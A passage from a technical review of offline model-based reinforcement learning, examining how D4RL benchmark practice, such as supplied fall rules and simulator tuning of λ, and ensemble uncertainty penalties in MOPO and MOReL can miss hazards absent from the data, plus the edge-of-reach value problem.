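Six years after its release, D4RL is still a standard test for new methods, though researchers often use only part of it. Kim and Oh's comparison covers 29 datasets: 15 for the running robots, eight for Adroit and six for AntMaze. It leaves out Maze2D, Kitchen and both driving families, CARLA and Flow. In *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use D4RL and NeoRL, another general suite, to test a method that makes its dynamics model deliberately pessimistic. Both papers aim to correct excessive pessimism in earlier methods. On these tasks, excessive pessimism lowers the score, but too little pessimism does so only if it reduces the average return.

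Some scores are now near or above the reference. Kim and Oh's method exceeds 110 on four of the 15 datasets for the running robots. It scores at most 1.6 on four of the eight Adroit datasets, so D4RL still contains hard tasks, but they are hard because they require dexterity.

Every version of D4RL contains falls, but the number depends on the release. TensorFlow's catalogue lists 3,064 episodes for Hopper's medium dataset in version 0, 6,328 in version 1 and 2,187 in version 2. The developers issued version 2 partly to fix Hopper's performance. Development has since moved to Minari, a library of offline datasets that includes a reproduction of D4RL, in which some datasets differ from the originals.

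Newer general suites mostly make the tasks harder without changing what the score counts. OGBench, released in 2024, tests whether an agent can reach goals that it receives at test time. Its tasks include larger mazes, a humanoid robot, and puzzles with cubes and buttons, and its score is the share of attempts that succeed. One maze has teleporters that sometimes drop the robot into a closed-off area. Planning researchers would call this a dead end, but the robot loses only the attempt, which is scored like any other failure to reach the goal. NeoRL-2, the successor to NeoRL, is a partial exception because at least one of its tasks includes a safety constraint.

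## What methods are told before they are tested

Falls are the clearest hazard in D4RL's most widely used tasks, which involve running robots. Model-based methods usually don't have to learn what a fall is, because researchers copy the simulator's own test for falling into the training code. Researchers also tend to choose λ and other settings by running finished policies in the test simulator, where a fall only lowers the score. Both practices have sensible reasons behind them, but they make a high score weaker evidence that a method can avoid danger without help.

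### The simulator's own test for a fall

The dynamics model in a method such as MOPO predicts the next state and the reward. It doesn't predict whether the episode is over, so the researchers' code has to supply that. One synthetic step in Hopper goes like this:

1. The policy chooses motor commands for the current state.
2. The dynamics model predicts the reward and the next state, which includes the robot's height and lean.
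3. A few hand-written lines of code compare the predicted height and lean with the simulator's own limits.
4. If the predicted state is within the limits, the rollout can continue, and the learner moves Q(s, a) towards r̃ + γQ(s′, a′). If it is outside them, the rollout stops and the target is r̃ alone.

The last step has a large effect. Suppose the robot earns 3 points per step and γ is 0.99, so staying upright indefinitely is worth about 300. An action that keeps the robot upright has a target of 3 + 0.99 × 300 = 300, while an action that makes it fall has a target of 3, which is 297 points lower. In the earlier example of the hard push, the uncertainty penalty removed 0.5 points with λ = 1 and 2.5 with λ = 5. Training therefore strongly favors staying upright even if the uncertainty penalty is zero.

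A method would learn this less reliably from the data alone. The simulator stops at the fall, so the dataset has no record of what a fallen robot does next, and a dynamics model without the rule might predict that it keeps hopping. The rule also covers falls missing from the dataset. Walker2d's expert data may contain almost no falls, but the code still detects any that the model predicts. In the warehouse example, disclosing the hazard meant labelling accidents in the logs, whereas here the learner has a correct label for every state the model can predict.

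Even with the rule, the dynamics model must predict which actions lead to a fall, and the code can't flag a fall that the model fails to predict. Park and Lee (2024), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning*, supplied the true rule, but their method's score often rose during training and then suddenly dropped to zero. They attribute this mainly to dynamics models that sometimes missed a fall and predicted that the robot would keep moving forward.

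Researchers have been open about giving their methods the termination rule. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) states in an appendix that it assumes the termination conditions are known, and that this is common among model-based methods. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) does the same, but a footnote calls access to the rule "a limiting and unrealistic assumption". *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) lists the termination rule, the discount and the maximum episode length as known to the learner, while the rewards and the dynamics have to be learned from data.

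Jackson and colleagues kept the rule so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. This is reasonable, because if a new method had to learn the rule and scored lower, readers couldn't tell whether the method itself or the lack of a given rule caused the lower score. But researchers can avoid this problem by reporting results both with and without the rule.

A better defence of supplying the rule is that engineers often know it. The maker of a legged robot can measure its height and tilt and write down safe limits for both. Supplying the rule is realistic in that case, and a good score is some evidence that the method can avoid a danger somebody has already specified. It is much weaker evidence for a task like intensive care, where, as Killian and colleagues argue, nobody may be able to list the unsafe regions in advance.

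### Learning the ending from data

Park and Lee also ran their method on eight AntMaze datasets with the rule replaced by a small neural network trained to predict endings. The sum of the eight success rates, out of a possible 800, fell from 461.8 to 232.6. Four of the datasets, called "diverse", come from a robot walking to randomly chosen goals, so they contain few useful examples of an ending. On these four, the total fell from 233.2 to 66.8, and on one the success rate fell from 60.2% to zero. On the other four, the total fell from 228.6 to 165.8.

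An AntMaze episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, so this experiment is about recognising success. It shows that a rare ending can be hard to learn. Missing the goal hides a good outcome from the learner, but in Hopper, missing a fall would make a bad outcome look harmless.

Falls may be easier to learn than goals because the rule that defines them is simple. *FaST* (2026), which generates synthetic transitions for offline learning, trains a classifier to recognise endings in D4RL's running tasks. Endings make up less than 1% of the transitions in the "medium-replay" datasets, which record an agent's experience as it learned. The classifier consists of 50 decision trees that split the data on one variable at a time, which suits a rule made of separate limits on height and angle. Every tree trains on the full dataset, because the usual random samples could leave out the falls. The classifier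 removes the need to copy the limits, but its designers still used their knowledge of what kind of rule it was.

*Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) also learns when Hopper and Walker2d episodes end, in this case to estimate a policy's return from logged data. The format of the data makes this harder. According to *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the transitions that end an episode in the original D4RL datasets don't contain valid next states, so the fallen position is missing from the records most useful for learning when episodes end.

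Some methods seem to depend on these endings more than others. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) removed the forced ending from Hopper and trained online agents on the modified task. MBPO, the model-based method that MOPO builds on, struggled, while ALM, another model-based method, and SAC, a model-free one, earned about as much as before. These agents gathered their own experience, so the result doesn't carry over directly to offline learning. It would be more informative to train MOPO and MOReL on Hopper's offline data with a learned ending and count the falls.

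### Tuning where a fall is free

Researchers have to choose settings such as λ and rollout length before training. MOPO's theoretical value for λ doesn't apply in practice, so they commonly train a policy with each of several settings, run each one in the test simulator, and report the best result. For example, when Park and Lee ran MOPO on tasks with camera images, they tried λ = 3 and λ = 10 and kept the better one for each dataset.

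Some settings can be tuned without test runs. Wang and colleagues chose their rollout length based on how accurately the model predicted held-out data, using one step for Walker2d and HalfCheetah and five steps where the model was more accurate. But they set the proportion of synthetic data in training by trying five values and choosing the best for each group of tasks.

The choice of setting can matter more than the method. Park and Lee's method adds pessimism by giving extra weight to the worse outcomes among its rollouts, and a setting τ controls how much. It adds none at τ = 0.5 and more as τ falls. The table shows their normalised scores on three datasets.

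| Dataset | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 103.4 | 102.7 | 81.4 | 38.6 |
| Walker2d, medium | 26.3 | 74.9 | 60.3 | 34.8 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 48.6 | 60.5 | 88.5 | 98.7 |

The most pessimistic setting is the best for the first dataset and the worst for the other two. Park and Lee's main results use the best τ for each dataset, and they also publish the full set of scores. They advise users to start at 0.1 and raise τ until performance begins to drop. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot it would mean deploying less and less cautious policies until one performed badly.

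Testing four values of λ, with five training runs per value and 100 episodes per policy, takes 2,000 episodes for one dataset. If one episode in 20 ended in a fall, the researchers would see 100 falls before choosing a policy, and none would appear in the published score unless the chosen policy also fell. If the test contains no hazards, the same procedure favours whichever λ earns the most points.

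Without test runs, the result depends partly on luck. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), a language model twice built a Hopper controller from the same medium-replay dataset, without testing in the simulator as it built them. The two controllers scored 45.81 and 12.52. A researcher who tested both and reported the better one would publish 45.81, but someone who could build only one might well have got the controller that scored 12.52.

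### Putting a limit on test runs

Jackson and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call offline reinforcement learning is offline training followed by online selection. They distinguish this from the strict "zero-shot" case, where the researcher trains one policy and deploys it without further changes. Researchers rarely report how many test runs they used for tuning, so a higher score may reflect a better algorithm or just more attempts. Some also use different settings for each task, in effect testing a different method on each one.

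They instead define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each setting, and they state the number of test runs explicitly. For each method and dataset, they draw settings at random from these ranges and train 20 policies. They run each policy for many episodes and store the scores. They can then use these scores to simulate tuning repeatedly without running the policies again.

In each simulation, Jackson and colleagues draw eight of the 20 policies and let a *bandit* algorithm choose among them. A bandit algorithm decides which option to try next when each trial gives only a noisy result. Their version favours policies that have scored well so far, but gives a bonus to those it has tried less. Each trial gives the return of one episode. After a given number of trials, they take the policy that looks best and record its true average score. They repeat this 500 times and plot the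 average result against the number of trials.

Jackson and colleagues tested ten methods on nine D4RL datasets, three for the running robots and six for other tasks, including mazes, the kitchen and the pen-twirling hand. The model-based methods were MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, which combines MOPO's synthetic rollouts with CQL's pessimistic values. On the six datasets without running robots, none of the three ranked above sixth for any number of trials, and none beat *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the logged actions. Of D4RL's task families, the papers that introduced these three methods had used only locomotion, by Jackson and colleagues' count.

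Uncertainty penalties may still work outside locomotion. Jackson and colleagues took the settings from ranges in the original papers, which were chosen for running robots, and other ranges might have done better. They also built a new method, MoBRAC, which keeps MOPO's dynamics model but trains the policy with ReBRAC, a newer relative of TD3+BC. MoBRAC beat the older model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three, so part of the weakness lay in how the policy learned from the rollouts. But good scores on running robots, achieved with tuned settings and the rule for falling supplied, were a poor guide to other tasks.

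Performance was erratic even on the running robots. When Jackson and colleagues tested their own version of MOPO on Hopper's medium dataset, it averaged 46.6 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 51.1. With a spread that wide, some runs must have scored close to the expert and others close to zero. Without access to the simulator, a user can't test the runs and discard the bad ones.

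More testing did not always lead to a better choice. With ReBRAC on Hopper's medium dataset, Jackson and colleagues found what they call *distractor policies*, which had lower average scores than the best policies but higher scores in their best episodes. As the bandit tried each policy for the first time, it became more likely to select a distractor, so the true quality of its choice temporarily fell. The dip was larger with more policies to choose from.

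For example, suppose a steady policy always scores 95, and an erratic one scores 105 in 30% of episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 59.5. After one episode each, the erratic policy looks better 30% of the time. With four such erratic policies, the chance that at least one beats the steady policy after one episode each is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. In Hopper, a low return usually means an early fall, so a distractor is probably a policy that hops fast and sometimes falls over. People who can run only a few real trials are the most likely to pick such a policy.

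Tuning in the simulator is still useful for research, because it shows what an algorithm can achieve with good settings. It also resembles some real development work. A robotics company can hang a robot from a harness and try several policies without breaking anything, although nobody can do the equivalent with a patient. An alternative is to choose settings from the data alone. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by estimating each policy's performance with a learned model, and reports little loss in performance. But if the data lack a hazard, a model trained on them may lack it too, and its estimates would then not account for it.

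The protocol of Jackson and colleagues shows how much tuning a method uses, but it measures this in episodes, so an episode that ends in a fall counts the same as any other. If falls were very harmful, the number of falls would matter more. With eight policies that each fall in 30% of episodes, the bandit has a 94% chance of at least one fall by the time it has tried each policy once.

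## How an uncertainty penalty can miss a hazard

MOPO subtracts λu from the reward at each synthetic step, and neither λ nor u measures harm. The case for expecting this to keep an agent out of danger rests on three premises:

1. Hazardous states lie outside the offline dataset.
2. The uncertainty estimate u is high outside the dataset.
3. The penalty is larger than the extra reward that the model predicts for going there.

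If all three hold, a policy trained on penalised rewards avoids hazardous states without anyone having to list them. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* similarly argues that, with well-calibrated uncertainty and a properly tuned λ, MOPO should make only safe improvements on the behaviour policy. "Safe" in this context usually means that the new policy earns at least as much reward as the old one, which is a weaker claim than avoiding harm.

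Suppose a warehouse robot has always used the same route, which returns 7 per delivery. A side corridor offers a shortcut that no logged robot has taken. The dynamics model predicts that the shortcut returns 10, and u adds up to 0.5 along the way. For simplicity, ignore discounting, treat the known route as free of uncertainty, and assume that rollouts cover the whole trip, since short ones bring in errors from the value function too. The shortcut's penalised return is 10 − 0.5λ, so the robot takes it whenever

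λ < (10 − 7) / 0.5 = 6.

With λ = 10, the shortcut is worth only 5, so the robot keeps to its usual route. If the corridor has an open stairwell, the penalty prevents a fall.

### Hazards that the data cover

Now suppose that the logs contain thousands of trips through the corridor, and that the robot injured someone on many of them. With so many examples, the networks predict the robot's movements accurately, and the total uncertainty drops to 0.01. If the reward deducts 100 for an injury, the model predicts a low return and the policy avoids the corridor even without the uncertainty penalty (λ = 0). If the reward counts only deliveries, the penalty has little effect. The shortcut is still worth 9.9 with λ = 10, and λ would have to exceed 300 to keep the robot out.

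The estimate is meant to capture *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from limited data. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes this from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and noise in the sensors. More data reduce epistemic uncertainty whether they show deliveries or injuries.

MOPO's u is built from predicted standard deviations, so it also reflects some of the environment's randomness. It could therefore stay high for a hazard that the dataset covers well but whose effects are erratic, such as a patch of ice. But it would be just as high for gravel that shakes the robot harmlessly, and low for a drop that every logged robot fell down in the same way.

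### Agreement on a wrong prediction

The penalty is designed for unseen hazards, where it depends on the networks disagreeing. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adapts MOPO to games, explicitly assumes that models tend to make different predictions where the data are uninformative and similar predictions where the data are informative. But nothing in training forces networks to disagree where there are no data.

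The logged floor is flat, so a forward command always moves the robot 0.50 metres and leaves its height unchanged. Five networks with different starting weights all learn this rule. At the edge of the stairwell, they predict movements of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 metres, with no change in height. No prediction is more than 0.01 metres from the average, about the same as on familiar floor, but the robot actually drops four metres. The data contain no sign that the floor might end, so any additional networks would also predict a solid floor.

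Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, distinguishes three sources of error: noise, uncertainty about a model's parameters, and a model inadequate for the task. The spread across an ensemble can reflect at most the uncertainty about parameters, and sharing components restricts it further. In the robot model Singh examined, each of the five networks shared 89% of its parameters with the others, so they could disagree only about information that the shared part passed on.

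Researchers differ on how serious this is. *UNIQ* (2026) describes ensemble disagreement as a reliable signal that is low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones, though its scale varies between tasks. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that neural networks are known to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and that ensembles only partly correct this. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses MOPO's estimate because it is simple and scales well, but acknowledges that predicted uncertainty may not match the true dynamics outside the data.

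The uncertainty estimate can look unreliable even on a very simple task. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an agent on a line from −10 to 10 that takes steps of up to 1 in either direction. They trained an ensemble on logs of the agent walking towards 0, then measured its uncertainty for every combination of position and step. Uncertainty was often low for combinations that were not in the logs. The paper promotes a different detector, which did better in this test. Low uncertainty may also have been correct in some of these cases. If a step simply adds to the agent's position, a network that has seen part of the line could predict the rest well, but the same low uncertainty would be wrong if the line had a hole in it.

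Confident mistakes also matter even when they are rare, because training searches for routes with a high penalised return. Suppose there are 100 unseen hazardous routes, each with a 2% chance that the networks wrongly agree on a high return. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and training will tend to find it.

### One dataset, two buildings

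Even when u is clearly above zero, a large enough predicted reward can outweigh the penalty. To see what this means for benchmarks, imagine two warehouses that are identical everywhere the logged robots have been. In the first, the corridor has a solid floor, and the shortcut's true return is 10. In the second, the corridor has an open stairwell. A fall there subtracts 100 from the return, so the shortcut's true return is −90.

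The robots never entered the corridor, so the two buildings produce the same dataset. For any given λ, training with the same random seeds therefore produces the same networks, uncertainty estimates and policy for both buildings.

| λ | Penalised return of the shortcut | Route taken | True return, solid floor | True return, open stairwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | Shortcut | 10 | −90 |
| 5 | 7.5 | Shortcut | 10 | −90 |
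| 10 | 5 | Known route | 7 | 7 |

A researcher who tunes λ for score in the first building will choose a value below 6, because that scores 10 instead of 7. The same choice in the second building sends the robot down the stairs. If the fall lowered the score by 1,000 or by a million, the table's first four columns would be unchanged, and the threshold would still be 6 because it depends only on the predicted gain and the uncertainty.

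Whether the penalty keeps the robot off the shortcut also depends on the other routes available. With λ = 10, the shortcut's penalised return of 5 is still far above its true return of −90, and the robot avoids it only because another route returns 7. If that route returned 4, the threshold for λ would rise to 12, and the robot would take the shortcut. For the penalised return to be no higher than the true one, λ would have to be at least 200.

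Now suppose the networks agree more closely, so that the total uncertainty is 0.05. The threshold rises to 3 / 0.05 = 60. With λ = 10, the shortcut's penalised return is 9.5, and the robot takes it in both buildings. λ would have to be at least 2,000 for the penalised return to be a true lower bound. Underestimating u by a factor of ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. The researcher in the first building would see no drop in the score.

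MOReL's hard boundary is more robust to high predicted rewards because the rollout ends at the first unknown step. But if the disagreement is below MOReL's threshold, the shortcut keeps its full predicted return of 10.

A cleverer algorithm can't tell the buildings apart from the logs alone either. Kidambi and colleagues prove a related limit, that when the best policy needs actions missing from the data, there are tasks where every offline method must fall short by at least a certain amount. A policy that avoids the shortcut gives up 3 points in the first building, while one that takes it scores 97 points less than the known route in the second. Deciding whether 3 points are worth the risk requires some idea, from outside the dataset, of how bad the corridor could be. A MOPO user who suspects a stairwell can raise λ, but this also discourages every other unfamiliar action and lowers the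 score in the building with a solid floor.

### What the guarantees require

MOPO and MOReL both come with proofs, and the stairwell doesn't contradict either of them. It violates their assumptions.

Yu and colleagues call u *admissible* if it is at least as large as the model's true error at every state and action, which their proof requires. An estimate that is correct everywhere in the warehouse except at the edge of the stairwell, where it is too small, is not admissible, and a policy that maximises the penalised return may head for that edge. The dataset can't be used to check the assumption there, because it contains no steps over the edge.

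In theory, λ = γr_max / (1 − γ), where r_max is the largest absolute reward, so λ depends on how large a penalty can be. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 1 on rewards gives the λ of 99 mentioned earlier, while a possible penalty of −100 would raise it to 9,900. But whoever sets λ has to know that −100 is possible, and they can't learn that from logs without falls. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out that the theory behind both methods assumes the reward function is known, but in practice MOPO learns the reward from data. Yu and colleagues advise raising λ if u underestimates the true error, but a user can check whether it does only where the true outcome is known.

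They also describe measuring model error as the distance between the predicted and actual next states. This requires the value of a state to change no faster than some fixed rate as the state changes, which they say is generally impossible to verify. If moving one centimetre near a stairwell changes the return from 10 to −90, that rate must be at least 100 points per centimetre, and λ has to grow in proportion.

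MOReL's proof relies on a limit, α, on the model's error at every known step. An α of 0.01 means that the model misplaces up to 1% of the probability there. Small errors add up over a long episode. Leaving aside errors about where episodes start, the theorem allows the return in the pessimistic model to exceed the true return by up to

2γr_max α / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and α = 0.01, this comes to 198, which guarantees almost nothing because all possible returns lie between −100 and 100. Reducing the excess to about 2 would require an α of 0.0001. In practice, MOReL checks only whether the networks disagree, and at the stairwell they would agree closely enough to pass.

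Ordinary benchmark scores can also fall short of what theory predicts. MOPO should at least roughly match the behaviour policy, but on a D4RL Hopper dataset that includes expert data, it scored 23.7 in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, while behaviour cloning scored 111.9. A poor uncertainty estimate could explain MOPO's low score, but so could imperfect training of the policy.

Newer guarantees have similar conditions. In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) evaluate each action with ten dynamics models and base its value on the five least favourable predictions, with extra weight on the worst. They prove that this estimate is a lower bound on the true return if the true dynamics are among the ten models, and argue that good data coverage makes this condition easy to meet. The condition fails at an unseen stairwell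 if all ten models predict a solid floor, because even the least favourable prediction then misses the drop.

Their experiments provide some evidence in favour of pessimism. On HalfCheetah, the method's estimate of its own return stayed below the true return throughout training, and spikes in uncertainty coincided with drops in estimated value. Kidambi and colleagues similarly found that the return in MOReL's pessimistic model never greatly exceeded the real one. These results suggest that the methods respond to uncertainty as intended. They provide less evidence about hazards that the models fail to detect, since a confident mistake would produce no spike in uncertainty and HalfCheetah has no hazards.

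### How closely the estimates follow model error

With a simulator, researchers can compare u with the model's true error. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) made the first thorough comparison on D4RL in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained dynamics models on one dataset and tested them on others that different policies had collected with the same robot.

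They also ran a harder test, aimed at the model errors that a policy would exploit. They trained policies inside the model without a penalty and picked those whose predicted returns were furthest above their true returns. They then replayed each imagined step in the real simulator to measure the model's error.

The table gives the rank correlation between each estimate and the true error. The correlation is 1 if the estimate ranks all the errors correctly and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

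| Estimate | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploited errors | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploited errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO: largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MOReL: largest gap between two networks | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

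The first three estimates help show where the model is wrong, but on HalfCheetah they became noticeably worse on the errors that policies exploit, the most important ones for a penalty to catch. The fourth, which an earlier method used for tasks with camera images, was almost unrelated to the model's error on HalfCheetah.

Lu and colleagues then tested how well the estimates could flag the steps with the worst 1% of errors. For the three better estimates, a step with one of these errors had a 92% to 93% chance of getting a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen other step. But because such large errors are rare, false alarms are common. Averaged over possible thresholds, about 20% to 26% of the flagged steps were among the worst 1%, compared with the 1% expected from random flagging. A user would still have to accept many false alarms or miss some of the worst errors.

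The same estimates were worse at detecting distance from the data, and sometimes assigned high certainty to steps far from it. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why model-based methods succeed, because a policy can learn from synthetic steps that are unfamiliar but correctly predicted. For safety, it means that a step can be outside the data without being rated highly uncertain.

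Lu and colleagues also searched for the settings that scored best on each of 12 D4RL datasets. The chosen λ ranged from 0.21 for one Walker2d dataset to 39.08 for one Hopper dataset. The uncertainty estimates differ in scale, so a larger λ doesn't necessarily mean a more cautious policy. The search raised the average score from 34.2 for MOPO to 65.2. But it selected settings by score, so a λ that would also keep the robot away from a hazard missing from the test got no credit for doing so.

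More recent measurements separate how well disagreement ranks prediction errors from how well it estimates their size. Singh tested the 2025 robotic world model whose designers use a MOPO-style penalty to train policies for physical robots. The test used ten 20-second recordings of a four-legged robot on flat ground, some of which may have been used to train the model. Over 100 predicted steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error, so it was very good at showing which predictions were worse.

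The spread was far too small, however. If it were an accurate standard deviation, about 68% of errors would fall within it, but only 16% did after one step and 4.6% over 100 steps. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the spread by 6.6 for one step and by 31 for 100 steps. Raising λ could compensate if the factor were always 6.6, but no single λ can correct for both factors.

The software contributed to the problem by feeding the average prediction back to every network after each step, which stops their differences from building up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Training the networks separately, without shared parts, also helped. Singh trained no policies, so the effect on behaviour is unknown, and the test used a flat floor, so it doesn't show how the estimate behaves at a ledge. But MOPO's proof requires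 u to be at least as large as the error, and an estimate can rank every error correctly and still be too small everywhere.

Disagreement between models can become a poor guide to which predictions have the largest errors as inputs move further from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared five separately trained models that predict features of camera images of a running robot. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when a policy trained for the task chose the actions, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random.

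Disagreement performed better in two other model families, with correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 in tests that included unfamiliar states and actions. Vakalis also tried adding a measure of distance from the training data. This slightly improved the ranking in the family used to design the measure but slightly worsened it in the other two, so a correction that works for one model may need new tests before use with another.

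## What high scores show about uncertainty penalties

Uncertainty penalties raise scores on D4RL. Without one, a policy trained on short rollouts from a learned model usually fails on the running tasks. Sims and colleagues tested the standard explanation, that the penalty keeps the policy away from places where the dynamics model is wrong, by removing the model's errors altogether. Most of the scores collapsed, which suggests that avoiding those errors is not the main reason the penalty helps. If it were, a high score would be some evidence that the penalty can handle unfamiliar dangers, such as a stairwell where the model predicts solid floor.

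### Scores with a perfect model

Sims and colleagues kept the standard procedure, with rollouts of one or five steps starting from states in the dataset, but replaced the learned dynamics model with the simulator. The predictions are then exact, so the uncertainty is zero, and so is the penalty for any λ. This makes MOPO identical to other penalty-based methods such as MOBILE (2023), which penalises steps where the models' predictions imply different values for the next state. If model error were the only obstacle, the resulting algorithm should do at least as well as any of these methods does with a learned model.

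The table compares normalised scores for MOBILE, using a learned model and its penalty, with scores for the same procedure under the true dynamics.

| Dataset | Learned model, with penalty | True dynamics, penalty zero |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 |
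| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

A score of 6.1 in Hopper is a return of about 180, which a robot hopping at the expert's pace would earn in 55 steps. Even with a perfect model and the correct rule for falls, the learner trained a policy that fell early in the episode. HalfCheetah's scores hardly changed on two of its three datasets. One likely reason is that falling doesn't end a HalfCheetah episode, so even a badly trained policy can keep earning reward.

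Sims and colleagues also blended the learned model with the simulator in varying proportions for Walker2d's medium-expert dataset. MOPO failed as the model became more accurate, even though they retuned λ for these tests.

"The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" describes its result as a failure of all existing methods with uncertainty penalties, including MOReL. That slightly overstates the result, because the problem the paper identifies comes from short rollouts, and the original MOReL used rollouts of 400 or 500 steps.

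### Edge-of-reach states

An online agent plays whole episodes, so it can try actions in the states it reaches. But a rollout stops after k steps, so the learner gets no data on what would have happened next. Sims and colleagues call a state *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it from the dataset's states in exactly k steps, but no policy can reach it in fewer.

Suppose a robot can stand at four positions in a row, A, B, C and D, and the logged data contains only moves between A and B. Each rollout starts at A or B and lasts two steps. A rollout from A can move to B and then C, and one from B can move to C and then D. These rollouts include transitions that start at A, B and C, so the learner updates the values of all three. No transition starts at D, because every rollout that reaches D stops there. The learner therefore uses D's value as a target when it updates C, but never updates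 D's value.

Suppose every step earns 1 and γ is 0.9, so the correct value of each position is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If the network estimates D at 20, the learner calculates C as 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, B as 18.1 and A as 17.29. The error shrinks by a tenth at each step back but still reaches every position.

The error can also grow, because one network estimates all four values, and raising its estimate for C tends to raise its estimate for D. Suppose the network always puts D 20% above C. Each update then multiplies C's value by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and adds 1. Even if C starts at the correct value of 10, it passes 49,000 after 100 updates. Meanwhile the policy learns to head for D, but the agent never gets to test D's estimated value.

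This is the same problem as with the unseen action whose value the learner guessed was 9, except that here the unchecked value is for a state at the end of a rollout.

Values on D4RL do grow in this way. With a learned model and no penalty, the estimated values for Walker2d's medium-expert dataset passed 10¹⁰. The rewards in the rollouts averaged 3.96 per step, the same as under the true dynamics. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 3.96 at every step forever gives a discounted return of only 396. Estimates this large would require rewards of around 10⁸ per step, so a model that exaggerates rewards can't be the cause. Predicted and true rewards were also close for HalfCheetah's medium dataset (4.89 and 5.01) and Hopper's medium-replay dataset (2.37 and 2.44).

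The model could still make rare but important errors that don't show up in average rewards, such as failing to predict a fall. Park and Lee blamed missed falls for the sudden drops in their method's scores. A missed fall adds at most a few hundred points of imagined return, which is far too little to explain values of 10¹⁰ but enough to mislead a policy. Model errors may therefore hurt performance on D4RL even if they don't cause the values to explode.

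For a more direct test, Sims and colleagues built a small environment in which an agent moves on a plane and each action is added to its position. Rollouts used the true dynamics and lasted 10 steps, compared with 30 for a full episode. Returns improved for the first 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to steer the agent toward places it had never tried, and after about 160 rounds the agent was reaching edge-of-reach states and performance collapsed. The final policy moved the agent to an arbitrary spot at the edge, regardless of the rewards.

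They then repeated the training with the correct values filled in at edge-of-reach states. These were only 0.4% of the states used in training, but the agent learned the task. This is strong evidence that incorrect values at those states caused the failure in that environment. The evidence for D4RL is less direct because it depends on the collapse under true dynamics and the implausible size of the values.

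### Repairing the values without a penalty

Nobody can look up correct values in a real task, so Sims and colleagues proposed a practical substitute called Reach-Aware Value Learning, or RAVL. It drops the uncertainty penalty and trains several value functions, usually ten. Each one learns from a target that uses the lowest of their estimates:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′).

The value functions tend to agree where rollouts provide plenty of updates, so taking the minimum changes little there. At an edge-of-reach state, nothing makes their estimates agree. If ten functions give estimates of D's value ranging from 4 to 20, the target uses 4, which prevents the runaway growth. RAVL also includes a term that encourages the functions to differ.

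On the 12 D4RL datasets for running robots, RAVL averages 77.3, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 70.3 for a tuned version of MOPO. Under the true dynamics, RAVL averages 96.0 on the nine datasets in the table above, where the standard procedure averages 38.5. Sims and colleagues retuned RAVL's diversity setting for the true dynamics, whereas λ has no effect there, so the comparison favours RAVL somewhat, but tuning is unlikely to account for the 57-point gap.

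Repairing the values may be enough by itself, and Sims and colleagues suggest that a penalty on model uncertainty works because it happens to repair them too. Models tend to disagree more in states far from the data, which is where edge-of-reach states tend to be. In three datasets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's value functions was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27. These correlations fit the explanation, but they are modest, so the penalty probably has other effects as well.

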